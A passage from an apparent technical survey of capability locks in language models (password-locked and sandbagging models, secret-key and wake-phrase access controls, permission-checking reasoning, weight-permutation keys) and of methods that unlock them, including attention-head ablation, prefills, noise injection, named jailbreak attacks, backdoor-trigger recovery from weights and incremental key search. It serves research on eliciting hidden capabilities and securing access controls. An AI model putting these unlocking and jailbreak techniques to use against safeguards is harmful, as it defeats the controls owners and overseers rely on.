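*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) looks for the lock in a different part of the model, the attention heads, which are the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers treat a model's heads as a network, linking the quarter of all possible pairs whose outputs vary together most strongly across a set of questions. They then sort the heads into closely linked groups.

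In four models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters, attention heads had fewer links within their own groups when a prompt told the model to fail. The researchers picked the heads that lost the most links and switched them off at the last token of the prompt. On Mistral-24B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from about 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads instead gave about 22%. Accuracy under an honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points in any model.

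Finding these heads requires comparing suppressed and honest behaviour. To elicit honest behaviour, Niyigaba and colleagues use a prefill, which means they write the opening words of the model's reply, in this case a phrase that commits it to stating the correct answer. They reject the more obvious method of entering the password because "an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation". Anyone running the model on their own machine can use a prefill, and where it partly unlocks the model, it is a rough substitute for the password.

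They tested the method on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They also tried a variant that uses correct answers to train a few numbers attached to each selected head, instead of switching the head off. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
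|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill alone | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Selected heads switched off | 57.6 | 51.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Selected heads trained | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

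On the two password-locked models, a prefill or five solved examples did about as well as any other method, and neither involves looking inside the model. Editing the heads added at most about a point. Niyigaba and colleagues instead stress how far their trained heads outperform fine-tuning on these models. They don't report the models' scores with the password or without any attack, so R is unknown.

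Fine-tuning did poorly here partly because it had so few examples to learn from. The study's main tests used four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The comparison therefore shows that training a few well-chosen heads works better than fine-tuning when an attacker has only a handful of examples.

Switching off the selected heads helped most clearly on the circuit-broken instruct model, where it gave 36.8% accuracy and neither kind of prompt reached 30%. Switching off the heads whose activations changed most gave only 4.3%, so the network analysis found heads that this simpler comparison missed. These scores don't measure whether the model could still write coherent text, which the reference graft failed to preserve on a lock of this kind.

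The method did little for a lock that imitates a weaker model. On a DeepSeek maths model locked to copy Pythia-1B, the design Greenblatt and colleagues used, switching off the selected heads gave 10.9%, compared with 7.3% for the simpler choice of heads. This fits the suspicion that edits work best when the locked model already has the right answer but suppresses it. A maths problem requires many correct steps in a row, so a model that has been writing weak solutions may need more than the removal of a few components to write good ones.

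### Small changes to the weights

An edit to the activations has to be repeated every time the model runs, whereas an attacker can make a change to the weights once and pass on the result. Mack, Panickssery and Turner (2026), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, use rank-one adapters, about the smallest change one can make to a whole matrix of weights. A rank-one adapter replaces a matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are single lists of numbers. For an input h, the new output is

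(W + abᵀ)h = Wh + a(b · h).

The adapter uses two lists of numbers, a and b. It calculates how far the input points along b and adds that much of a to the output. In a model with a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, a and b have 7,168 entries in total, compared with about 12.8 million in a square matrix.

Tan and colleagues describe the method as placing these adapters on the matrices that attention uses to write to the residual stream, across a band of layers. It chooses the adapters with a tensor decomposition, which breaks a large block of numbers from the model's own computation into a few simple patterns. The method has recovered hidden abilities from locked models, but Mack and colleagues did not test it on circuit-broken ones. If the decomposition finds the right patterns without any recording of unlocked behaviour, this would be the kind of edit an owner should worry about most, because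 an attacker could build it without the password or a set of good answers. The attacker would still need a way to tell which candidate change had unlocked the model.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Routing Subspaces*, edit the activations over a band of layers, again using a difference between two averages. They either remove the position along that direction or reflect it to the other side. In the locked Qwen2.5-1.5B that Le and colleagues measured, reflecting −28 about zero would give +28. That is 58% of the way to the unlocked value, just short of the steep rise's midpoint at 61%, so it would probably partly open that lock. Unlike the reference graft, reflection needs no measured target, but an attacker still has to obtain the two averages. Like the rank-one adapters, the method has no published test against circuit breaking.

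Adding noise doesn't require finding a direction, which would make it the most convenient of these attacks, but the early results mostly haven't held up on password locks. Le and colleagues found that it recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap on their eleven models. Niyigaba and colleagues got about 15% accuracy on the two ordinary Mistral locks and almost nothing on the circuit-broken ones, which is worse than guessing. Noise worked better on models prompted to fail. It raised Qwen3-32B from about 27% to 56% on MMLU, although it slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score. Following an instruction to fail may be easier to disrupt than behaviour trained into the weights.

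How the researchers chose the noise probably matters as well. Tice and colleagues tested many noisy copies and kept the best, judging them on the same questions they used for their reported scores. Niyigaba and colleagues chose their settings on 400 separate questions and averaged five trials. A real attacker can keep the best copy, and Tice and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they tried more random draws, up to 100. But finding the best copy requires questions with known answers, and an attacker who has those and the weights can fine-tune the model instead.

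## Secret phrases for access control and the prompt attacks on them

Greenblatt and colleagues built their password locks to test methods of finding hidden abilities. Other researchers have built similar locks for practical use, mostly to let a company reserve some of a model's abilities for customers who have paid or hold a qualification. The company usually runs the model on its own servers, so an outsider has to guess the secret phrase, get it from a customer, or find a prompt that works without it.

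In 2024, Tang and colleagues proposed locking a model's premium features with a secret phrase, called a key prompt. The model refuses requests without the key. According to *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), someone with the weights can reactivate the locked features by fine-tuning. The paper also criticises the key itself, because an outsider can try to guess it and a customer can share it with people who haven't paid.

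### A key for restricted knowledge

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) locks part of a model's knowledge so that, for example, a licensed doctor might get detailed medical answers while the public gets a refusal. The key is a string of ten tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. Authorised users put it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a question.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, the comparison of paired answers that Greenblatt and colleagues used in some of their attacks. The key reverses the preference on restricted questions:

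key + restricted question → prefer the detailed answer to the refusal

restricted question alone → prefer the refusal to the detailed answer

On ordinary questions, the model always learns to prefer the detailed answer. If y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(f(y₊)/f₀(y₊)) − log(f(y₋)/f₀(y₋))]).

Here f is the probability that the model now gives an answer, f₀ is that probability before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one.

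The researchers tested restrictions on two kinds of knowledge. The first was medicine, with about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors, a fifth of them kept for testing. The second was a set of facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each. They first trained the model to memorise the facts about all 200, then restricted access to the facts about 20 of them. GPT-4 graded the medical answers, and the author answers were scored by how much of the reference answer's wording they reproduced.

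| Model and restricted knowledge | Original public model | After ordinary fine-tuning | Locked model with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, medicine | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama3-8B, medicine | 81.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama2-7B, invented authors | 0.281 | 0.947 | 0.933 |
| Llama3-8B, invented authors | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.976 |

Authorised users therefore lose almost nothing. But the original Llama models are free to download and have no lock, so an outsider who wants medical answers can already use a model that scores 75.4 or 81.2. The medical lock protects only the 9 to 11 points that the extra training and the key add. The author lock protects much more, because the facts it covers exist nowhere else.

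The author lock also leaks more than its overall accuracy suggests. On Llama2-7B, its decisions to answer or refuse were right 96.09% of the time, but only 400 of the 4,400 test requests asked for restricted facts without the key, so a model that answered everything would have scored 90.91%. The locked model answered 97.43% of the 4,000 requests it was supposed to answer, or about 3,897. Those made up 98.26% of all its answers, so it also answered about 69 of the 400 requests it should have refused, or 17%. The same calculation gives about 11% for Llama3-8B and 1% for Llama2-13B. The medical locks answered fewer than 1% of restricted questions without the key.

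Liu and colleagues ran only one attack, guessing the key. They tried ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens) on each model, and the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the 17% leak, unless a random key makes a model more likely to refuse than no key does.

Liu and colleagues conclude that only the exact key works. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys, so nobody will find the key by random guessing. But a random guess would rarely share even one token with the real key, so the test doesn't show what happens when nine of the ten tokens are right. An attacker who could see partial success might build up the key one token at a time.

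Li and Kim tried to reproduce these results on Llama2-7B. The model still refused medical questions without the key and answered them with it, but its accuracy and recall were substantially lower than Liu and colleagues had claimed. The author lock performed even worse and often refused people who had supplied the key.

### A wake phrase

An organisation that fine-tunes a commercial model through the developer's service receives an access code to use the resulting model. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make the model useless to anyone who steals that code. The researchers put a wake phrase, "Hey! SylphicMind!", before 90% of the training questions and keep the correct answers. The other 10% have no wake phrase, and their answer is always "Sorry, I don't know." Most of the data goes to teaching the model its job because refusing is easier to learn.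 In tests with different proportions, accuracy peaked when refusals made up about a tenth of the data.

The researchers locked six open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-7B scored 78.04% with the phrase, compared with 75.60% after ordinary fine-tuning, and answered 0.03% of questions without it. Mistral-7B lost about three points of accuracy and answered 3.66% without the phrase. GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model in the study, answered 1% of multiple-choice questions without the phrase but 19.45% of medical conversations, the highest rate for any model.

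Su and colleagues tested wrong wake words on two locks, one using the ordinary word "Vivid" and the other the invented name "SylphicMind". For the wrong words, they asked a language model for words of similar meaning and added two unrelated words and a string of random characters.

| Real wake word | Guess | Questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% | 60.04% |
| Vivid | Bright | 99.81% | 60.87% |
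| Vivid | Lively | 99.81% | 60.04% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.09% | 20.45% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17.29% | 10.97% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.53% | 2.70% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81% | 60.59% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| SylphicMind | SpiritConsciousness | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| SylphicMind | Echo, Spark or random characters | 0% | 0% |

An attacker trying words from a dictionary would soon open the first lock. They wouldn't even need to guess a synonym to see progress, because the model answered a third of the questions after "Spark". Su and colleagues say the owner would notice the many refusals caused by wrong guesses, but an attacker who starts getting answers after a few guesses won't cause many.

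They recommend invented names, which held up better, although "EtherealMind" opened the lock completely. The likely cause is that no refusal example in the training data contains a wrong wake word, the same gap that weakened Tan and colleagues' password locks.

Another problem is that the phrase is built from the model's name, so an employee who knows the name already knows most of the phrase. Su and colleagues see the name as an advantage, because a thief who resold access would have to keep using the real owner's name. But a reseller could add the phrase to each customer's question without the customer seeing it.

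### Jailbreaks that don't need the phrase

Guessing tests measure how well a lock recognises its credential, but not whether an attacker can use prompts to stop the model refusing. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested this, but He and colleagues did, on password locks they built. They followed the Greenblatt recipe but trained the model to refuse without the password instead of giving weak answers, which makes their lock similar to Tang and colleagues' key prompt.

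He and colleagues locked three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The locked abilities were maths, writing SQL database queries, summarising conversations and answering MMLU questions. Simple jailbreaks, such as telling the model that the world is about to end, failed, so they used four stronger attacks. Many-shot prompting fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo use another language model to write and refine the jailbreaks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the single-ability locks, alongside the results for Locket, their own design.

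| Attack | Password locks | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG | 25–87% | 1–3% |
| TAP | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 68–97% | 3–5% |

The best attack beat every password lock on most requests. A lock that makes the model refuse requests without the password is therefore weak even on a company's own servers, where attackers can't fine-tune the model. But He and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable". They didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these figures can't be converted into R.

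### Refusals matched to the customer's account

Locket controls access through customer logins instead of a secret phrase. The company selling access keeps one unrestricted model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each ability it wants to sell, which makes the model refuse requests for that ability. When a customer logs in, the company attaches the adapters for everything that customer hasn't bought, so someone who has paid for maths but not SQL gets the model with the SQL adapter attached.

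Training an adapter aims to keep the model's answers in ordinary conversations close to the original ones and to make refusals hard to undo. For each locked question, the training program looks for a small change δ to the model's activations, of size at most ε, that makes an answer most likely. It then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change. A jailbreak can influence the answer only through the activations, so this training can prepare the model for jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

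Attaching several adapters at once caused a new problem. Their effects added up, and the model started refusing everything, sometimes writing only "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues solved this by limiting the combined change. If ΔWᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to a layer, the sum is ΔW = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …, and they shrink it whenever

‖ΔW‖ > τ × the largest ‖ΔWᵢ‖ of any adapter.

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. For one of the models, τ = 0.8 kept three abilities fully locked without lowering the score on the fourth.

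In the main tests, Locket refused every ordinary request for a locked ability and lowered scores on other abilities by at most 7 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3-8B's maths score, which fell from 28% to 21% when He and colleagues locked SQL and MMLU, so a customer who had paid for maths would lose a quarter of the correct answers. The researchers attribute this drop to overlap between subjects, since MMLU includes maths questions. Most other scores changed little. Attaching an adapter at login took about a second.

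Locket's much lower attack success rates may come from its training against worst-case activations, which the password locks in the comparison lacked, rather than from removing the phrase. A password lock with the same adversarial training might resist jailbreaks just as well. He and colleagues considered adding adversarial training to a password lock but rejected the idea without testing it, because customers could still share the password and each new customer or ability would require more training.

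Sharing is a stronger argument against phrases. If every customer uses the same phrase, the owner can't tell who leaked it and has to retrain the model to replace it. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key among the limitations of their design. Customers can share a login too, but the owner can see unusual use of an account and close it without retraining the model.

Locket's guarantee applies to attackers who can only send questions and read answers. In the strongest tests, the attacker also has a copy of the locked model on which to develop jailbreaks, but He and colleagues use this only to find an upper limit on what prompts can do. An attacker who held the base weights wouldn't need a jailbreak, because the base model has no lock and running it without the adapters gives access to every ability at full strength. Someone who stole a version with the adapters already merged in would have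 to work harder, but could still use fine-tuning.

### Making the model check permissions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, also rely on the company to identify the user, but the model itself decides whether to answer. The company writes the user's permissions into the system prompt as labels such as "biology" or "cyber-security". Before answering, the model has to write down which permission the question needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. It should answer only if

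permissions needed ⊆ permissions held,

meaning that the user holds every permission the question requires.

The training data contains three kinds of case. The model answers when the user has the right permissions. It refuses when the user has only the wrong permissions, and when the user is a member of the public with none. The second case is the hardest because the prompt contains a genuine permission that doesn't cover the question.

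The method works for documents and software tools as well as for knowledge stored in the model. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.76% with the right permission, compared with 68.16% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, where each of the 57 subjects had its own label, the gap was larger, at 62.87% compared with 69.49%. An external filter that classified each question before it reached the model did worse on MMLU (55.50%) but nearly as well on WMDP (67.48%), which has only three labels. Such a filter may therefore be good enough when a company restricts only a few broad subjects.

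Li and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial prompt on WMDP. The first kind consisted of two handwritten jailbreaks, one dictating how the reply must begin and the other setting rules for its style. For the second, GPT-4o rewrote the questions using five types of persuasion, such as appeals to logic or expert endorsement. The third was PAIR, in which one model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's responses.

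When the user had the wrong permission, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time on any of the three models. Results for public users were just as good on the two larger models. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, answered 6.54% of public requests with no attack and 9.12% with the style rules.

The jailbreaks' success rates were far higher against Li and colleagues' version of SudoLM, but they are weak evidence about Liu and colleagues' design. Li and colleagues used permission labels instead of a secret ten-token key. On Qwen3-1.7B, their version answered every request from users with the wrong permission even before any attack, so the jailbreaks had no working access control to defeat. On Llama, it scored 24.35% on WMDP even for authorised users, which is about chance.

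The PAIR results are also weak evidence for Chain-of-Authorization. On the same SudoLM version, PAIR reduced the success rate from 100% to 6.39% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 78.64% to 0.27% on Llama. An attack that does much worse than asking the question directly isn't a demanding test, so the near-zero rates under PAIR add little to the other results.

Li and colleagues also inserted false statements into the model's reasoning, for instance that an authorised user lacked permission. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, which suggests that the written decision controls the answer. They tested only changes that turned permission into refusal. If the opposite change works as well, anyone who can write part of the model's reasoning can unlock the model. An attacker with the weights may not even need to do that, because the permission labels aren't secret and the attacker could grant themselves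 any permission in their own system prompt.

### Whether a lock survives more training

Li and Kim argue that developers should test such schemes separately for robustness and persistence. Robustness means resisting altered triggers and deliberate attempts to get round the lock. Persistence means surviving later training, including training that isn't aimed at the lock. For example, a company might accidentally weaken the lock when it updates its model with new data.

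In He and colleagues' comparison, a password lock on the maths ability of DeepSeek's maths model almost disappeared when they locked SQL as well. With only maths locked, the model's maths score without the password fell from 40% to zero. With both locked, the SQL lock worked, but the maths score without the password was 35%. They suggest that learning one refusal interfered with the other, which can happen when training changes all of a model's weights. Locket keeps the refusals in separate adapters and did not have this problem.

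Neither Liu and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested whether their locked models' refusals would survive fine-tuning. The Greenblatt study suggests that they wouldn't last long, since training on a few good answers was often enough to undo a password lock. A customer who fine-tunes a locked model could also remove the lock by accident, because their data may contain many helpful answers without the phrase.

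Li and Kim compare three schemes whose triggers have to do different things. Instructional Fingerprinting, which identifies the owner of a copied model, needs one trigger to produce one fixed response, and it worked every time in their tests before any further training. SudoLM has to classify each question as restricted or not, check for the key, and then give a full answer or refuse. SafeTrigger has to restore safe behaviour across many kinds of harmful request. Li and Kim conclude that hidden triggers work best when the link between trigger and behaviour is simple and affects little of what the model does. Hidden triggers therefore suit fingerprints better than access locks, which have to control a large share of a model's answers.

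### Reading a phrase from the weights

An attacker who has a locked model's weights might be able to find the secret phrase in them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, partly succeeded in doing this with triggers in small language models. The models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user's mistake.

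Khilar's method starts by subtracting the weights of the original public model from those of the fine-tuned one, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect certain tokens strongly, so the raw scores are nearly useless. The method corrects for this with at least five ordinary fine-tuned copies that have no trigger:

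z = (token's score in the suspect model − its average score in the clean copies) / its standard deviation in the clean copies

The method guesses the token with the highest z, excluding punctuation and short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary triggers in two kinds of model, without running the suspect model.

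The wake phrase "Hey! SylphicMind!" looks fairly similar to these triggers, since it is short, made of letters, and at the start of the prompt. A SudoLM key is much less similar because it has ten random tokens, many of which would be fragments or symbols that the method discards. Even if the method found one token and the attacker knew its position, the other nine would leave more than 10⁴⁰ possibilities. Khilar also says that the results don't extend to models much above a billion parameters, and most of the locks in this section are on models with seven billion or more.

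An owner could also hide the phrase. The person who plants the trigger in Khilar's study is in the position of a lock's owner. When Khilar penalised the telltale pattern during training, the scanning method failed on every model, while the trigger still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The pattern isn't what makes the trigger work, so an attacker couldn't disable a lock just by erasing the pattern. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time.

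Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a trigger so that no efficient inspection will find it. But the phrase locks in this section learn their triggers from examples. For that case, Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger check a model can learn this way. If Kaneko is right, a longer phrase might make the search harder but not impossible.

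For most attackers who have the weights, fine-tuning is easier than recovering the secret phrase, but it unlocks only their own copy. A recovered phrase would also unlock every other copy with the same lock, including one on the company's servers that the attacker can't retrain.

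## A key that rearranges the model's weights

An attacker who fine-tunes a phrase-locked model is already adjusting the weights that produce the good answers. El Feghali and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in their Tiered Language Models, published in June 2026. Their key rearranges some of the weights. Someone who downloads the model gets every weight, but some are in the wrong layers for the private ability.

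### What the key swaps

The key moves two kinds of component, attention heads and neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream h through one list of weights, r, and writes its result back through another list, o. Leaving out some constants, the neurons in a layer together add

Σ oᵢ φ(rᵢ · h)

to the residual stream, where φ is a fixed function and the sum runs over every neuron in the layer. Swapping two neurons exchanges both of their lists. Applying the same key twice puts everything back.

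Every swap is between two different layers. A swap within a layer would change nothing, because the formula is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry for neurons, and *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent result for attention heads. But a neuron that moves from layer 3 to layer 9 receives a different h and adds its result later in the calculation.

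The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The main key for each model covers about 5% of its parameters. It swaps 2 pairs of attention heads and 878 pairs of neurons in the smaller model, and 5 pairs of heads and 2,742 pairs of neurons in the larger one.

The number of ways to choose k swaps among N positions is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!),

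which for 878 swaps has thousands of digits. This overstates the number of keys that differ in effect, since only the layer in which a neuron ends up matters. But even if an attacker knew which 1,756 neurons take part, the smaller model has 12 layers, so each neuron could belong in any of 11 others. The number of combinations would still have more than a thousand digits. Blind guessing is therefore hopeless, and the lock's strength depends on whether an attacker can tell when part of a guess is right.

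### Training a model to work in two arrangements

An owner can't add a private ability just by applying such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary public model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They also applied a key to an ordinary 180-million-parameter model and then trained only the swapped weights on Spanish. Its loss on ordinary text (average next-token prediction error, so lower is better) started above 5, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model, and recovered only partly. Training the whole model for longer might have repaired more of the damage.

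Their solution is to train the model in both arrangements from the beginning, using ordinary web text. Call the loss L_pub in the published arrangement and L_key with the swaps applied. Each kind of weight follows its own gradient:

swapped weights: ∇L_key

all other weights: ½∇L_pub + ½∇L_key

The published arrangement still runs on the swapped weights, but training never uses its errors to update them. The other 95% of the model therefore has to learn to work around weights whose values suit other layers. This lets the owner change those weights later with less harm to the public model.

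In the second stage, the owner applies the key and trains only the swapped weights on private material. The training minimises

loss on private text with the key + 0.1 × drift of the public model,

plus a small penalty that discourages runaway changes to the swapped weights. The drift term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the public model's predictions on ordinary text have moved since the first stage. It is necessary because changing a weight for keyed users also changes it for everyone else. When the researchers weakened this term, the keyed model learned Spanish better but lost more of its earlier behaviour.

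The drift term covers only ordinary text, so this procedure does not train the public model to answer badly in Spanish. A demonstration can open a password lock by undoing the training that made the model give weak answers. The tiered model has no such training to undo, which is a good reason to expect it to resist a handful of demonstrations better.

### What authorised users get, and what it costs

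The researchers taught the smaller model Spanish, using two billion tokens of text, and taught a separate version the details of 400 invented people. They taught versions of the larger model Spanish, Turkish and Portuguese, and trained another to follow instructions. In each case, only the keyed model acquired the ability. The keyed model recalled the biographies perfectly.

The new skills were modest, as expected from such small models. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the public 650-million-parameter model treated the last word, "es", as the start of "español" and began repeating itself. The keyed model continued in fluent Spanish but gave the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. Asked for commentary on the end of a championship game, the public model kept repeating that the pass was a touchdown pass, while the keyed model described a winning play.

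The design also works with several keys. The researchers trained a 180-million-parameter model with three, adding German, then Turkish, then Spanish. A user at the third level applies all three keys and gets all three languages. The public model's loss changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

Running both arrangements at every training step roughly doubles the computing needed for pretraining. Running the keyed one every twentieth step adds 5% and produces a keyed model nearly as good. The public model also needs about 6% more steps to reach the same loss as an ordinary model, so the total increase is about 11%. Applying the key takes less than 4 milliseconds for models of up to a billion parameters. The researchers estimate that a compact version of the smaller model's key would take up 5.85 kilobytes.

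A small key is easy to distribute but also easy to leak, and it works for anyone who has it. An authorised user can also save the rearranged model and share it. Anyone who compares that copy with the published file can then recover the key, because both files contain the same blocks of numbers in different places. To replace the key, the owner would have to repeat the first stage of training, which builds the model around one particular key, and the old key would still unlock copies of the old model.

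### Fine-tuning on half the biographies

Each invented person has an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. No two people share a profession, hobby or salary, and the salaries are unrounded figures such as $83,472. In the test, the model reads three of these facts about a person and must supply the fourth exactly.

El Feghali and colleagues suppose that an attacker without the key has obtained 200 of the 400 biographies. The attacker fine-tunes all the weights of the public model on them, then tests it on the other 200. The researchers ran this attack on three models: an ordinary model, a tiered model before its private training, and the tiered model that had memorised all 400 people. All three learned the attacker's 200 biographies within a few passes, but none recalled the other 200, even after 100 passes.

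The first two models are controls that never saw the biographies, and the third did no better than either. So in this experiment R is about zero, and the attack taught the model only what was in the attacker's data.

El Feghali and colleagues describe this as a sharp contrast with password-locked models, which Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked with small amounts of good data. But the password-locked models mostly hid general skills such as coding and maths, where learning to solve one problem helps with others. El Feghali and colleagues hid invented facts, such as Alice's salary and Bob's hobby, and learning one of these doesn't help a model recover another. An attack that recovers none of the invented facts could therefore still restore a skill quickly.

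This objection has limits, because fine-tuning can sometimes bring back facts that don't follow from one another. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested models that had supposedly lost facts such as the years of historical events. They retrained each model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others chosen to be independent of them. The models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy. That figure includes the score from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so it isn't an R, but it shows that a test of this design can detect hidden facts. In the Greenblatt study, recovery spread between MMLU subjects, which also suggests that fine-tuning can restore independent facts, since most of the knowledge in one subject doesn't follow from another.

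Deeb and Roger found these high recovery rates for facts the models had learned in their original training. They warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make a defence look stronger than it is. The 400 biographies were added this way. A better comparison would be to train a password-locked model of the same size on the same biographies and run the same attack on it. If retraining on half the biographies restored the other half in that model but not in the tiered one, the contrast would be convincing.

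### The missing test on a skill

The researchers did not run a fine-tuning attack on Spanish or on instruction-following in the main study or its appendices. They had everything they needed to train the same three starting models on small amounts of Spanish, without the key, and compare how quickly each improved. If the model with hidden Spanish learned faster than the tiered model that had never had Spanish, the lock would be leaving some of the skill recoverable without the key.

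The result is hard to predict. The neurons that learned Spanish are still in the published file, and fine-tuning might make them useful in their present layers. But they learned to work with the inputs to other layers, so they might be no more useful than any other neurons. The public model's failure at Spanish before the attack doesn't rule out their being useful, because a model can contain useful parts that it can't use yet.

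Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a different design that stores each restricted subject in a removable module. They removed the module, then fine-tuned the remaining model and a control model trained without the restricted subject on 512 passages, about half a million tokens. The two models resisted the attack about equally well. This is encouraging for designs that remove the relevant weights, but the tiered model leaves them in the file.

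An attacker who wants only Spanish may not need to open the lock. An ordinary 180-million-parameter model trained on the same two billion tokens reached about the same Spanish loss as the keyed model. The researchers' Spanish training took about two and a half hours on eight H100s, and the text is public, so an attacker could teach Spanish to any similar model in perhaps 20 GPU-hours. The lock is more useful for data that the attacker can't get. The biographies are therefore a sensible test, even though they provide little evidence about skills.

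### Whether a partly correct key helps

In the second attack, the attacker knows some of the swaps. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of the key, starting at 5%, and averaged the results of 100 portions at each size. The model recalled almost none of the biographies until more than 90% of the key was applied, then its accuracy rose steeply. They conclude that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret than a soft access control".

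A nearly correct cryptographic key normally gives no sign that it is close. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't establish that this key has the same property. The model always gave its most likely next token, so its accuracy could stay at zero while the right answer became much more likely. Suppose half the key raised the probability the model assigned to someone's correct hobby from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The model would probably still name the wrong hobby, but the loss on the correct one, −ln p, would fall from 9.2 to 4.6.

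An attacker with 200 biographies could calculate this loss after every trial swap and keep the swaps that lowered it. The researchers report accuracy for whole answers and for individual tokens, but not loss, so it is unclear whether this search would make progress.

Ordinary text, which the attacker has plenty of, might also provide a signal. The model handles it well in the published arrangement and in the fully keyed one, but probably worse in between, because it never trained with half the swaps applied. The first correct swaps could make the model worse at handling ordinary text, but the attacker could still make progress if wrong swaps did more damage. Testing this requires comparing correct swaps with wrong ones, and the partial-key experiment used only correct ones.

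*I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) shows how much gradual feedback can help. A trading firm had set a puzzle that involved reassembling a network of 48 blocks from its separate layers, which could be arranged in about 10¹²² ways. Park had 10,000 examples of the original network's predictions. He first matched the two halves of each block by a pattern that training leaves in their weights. He then put the blocks in a rough order by the size of their output weights and swapped neighbours whenever this reduced the error, which reached zero after 72 swaps.

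That puzzle was easier than finding a tiered model's key, because Park had only 48 blocks to sort and each block changed its input only slightly, so a network in nearly the right order gave nearly the right predictions. But as with the image locks whose keys a simple search could find, the huge number of possible arrangements offered little protection once the attacker could measure progress.

The sharp rise above 90% may also be specific to exact recall. Qwen3-8B kept about two-thirds of its MMLU score with 5% of its parameters in the wrong places. A tiered model with 90% of its key applied has only about 0.5% of its parameters misplaced, so it might fail to reproduce an exact salary but still write reasonable Spanish. An attacker with that much of the key could also fine-tune the partly unlocked model, a combination the researchers didn't try.

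A mathematical result on a similar design gives only limited support for the lock's security. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hid a second image classifier inside a first, so that shuffling the weights with a secret key revealed it. They proved that deciding whether any shuffle makes a network good at a given task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and finding a shuffle that works for a particular trained model may be much easier. The proof also covers shuffles of individual weights, whereas the tiered key moves whole heads and neurons.

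Guo and colleagues also found that shuffling weights could make some networks good at a task they had never learned. An attacker might therefore find a useful arrangement that isn't the owner's key. A successful key search might also have created the ability instead of finding it, so anyone testing such a search should run it on a control model too.

### Traces in the sizes of the weights

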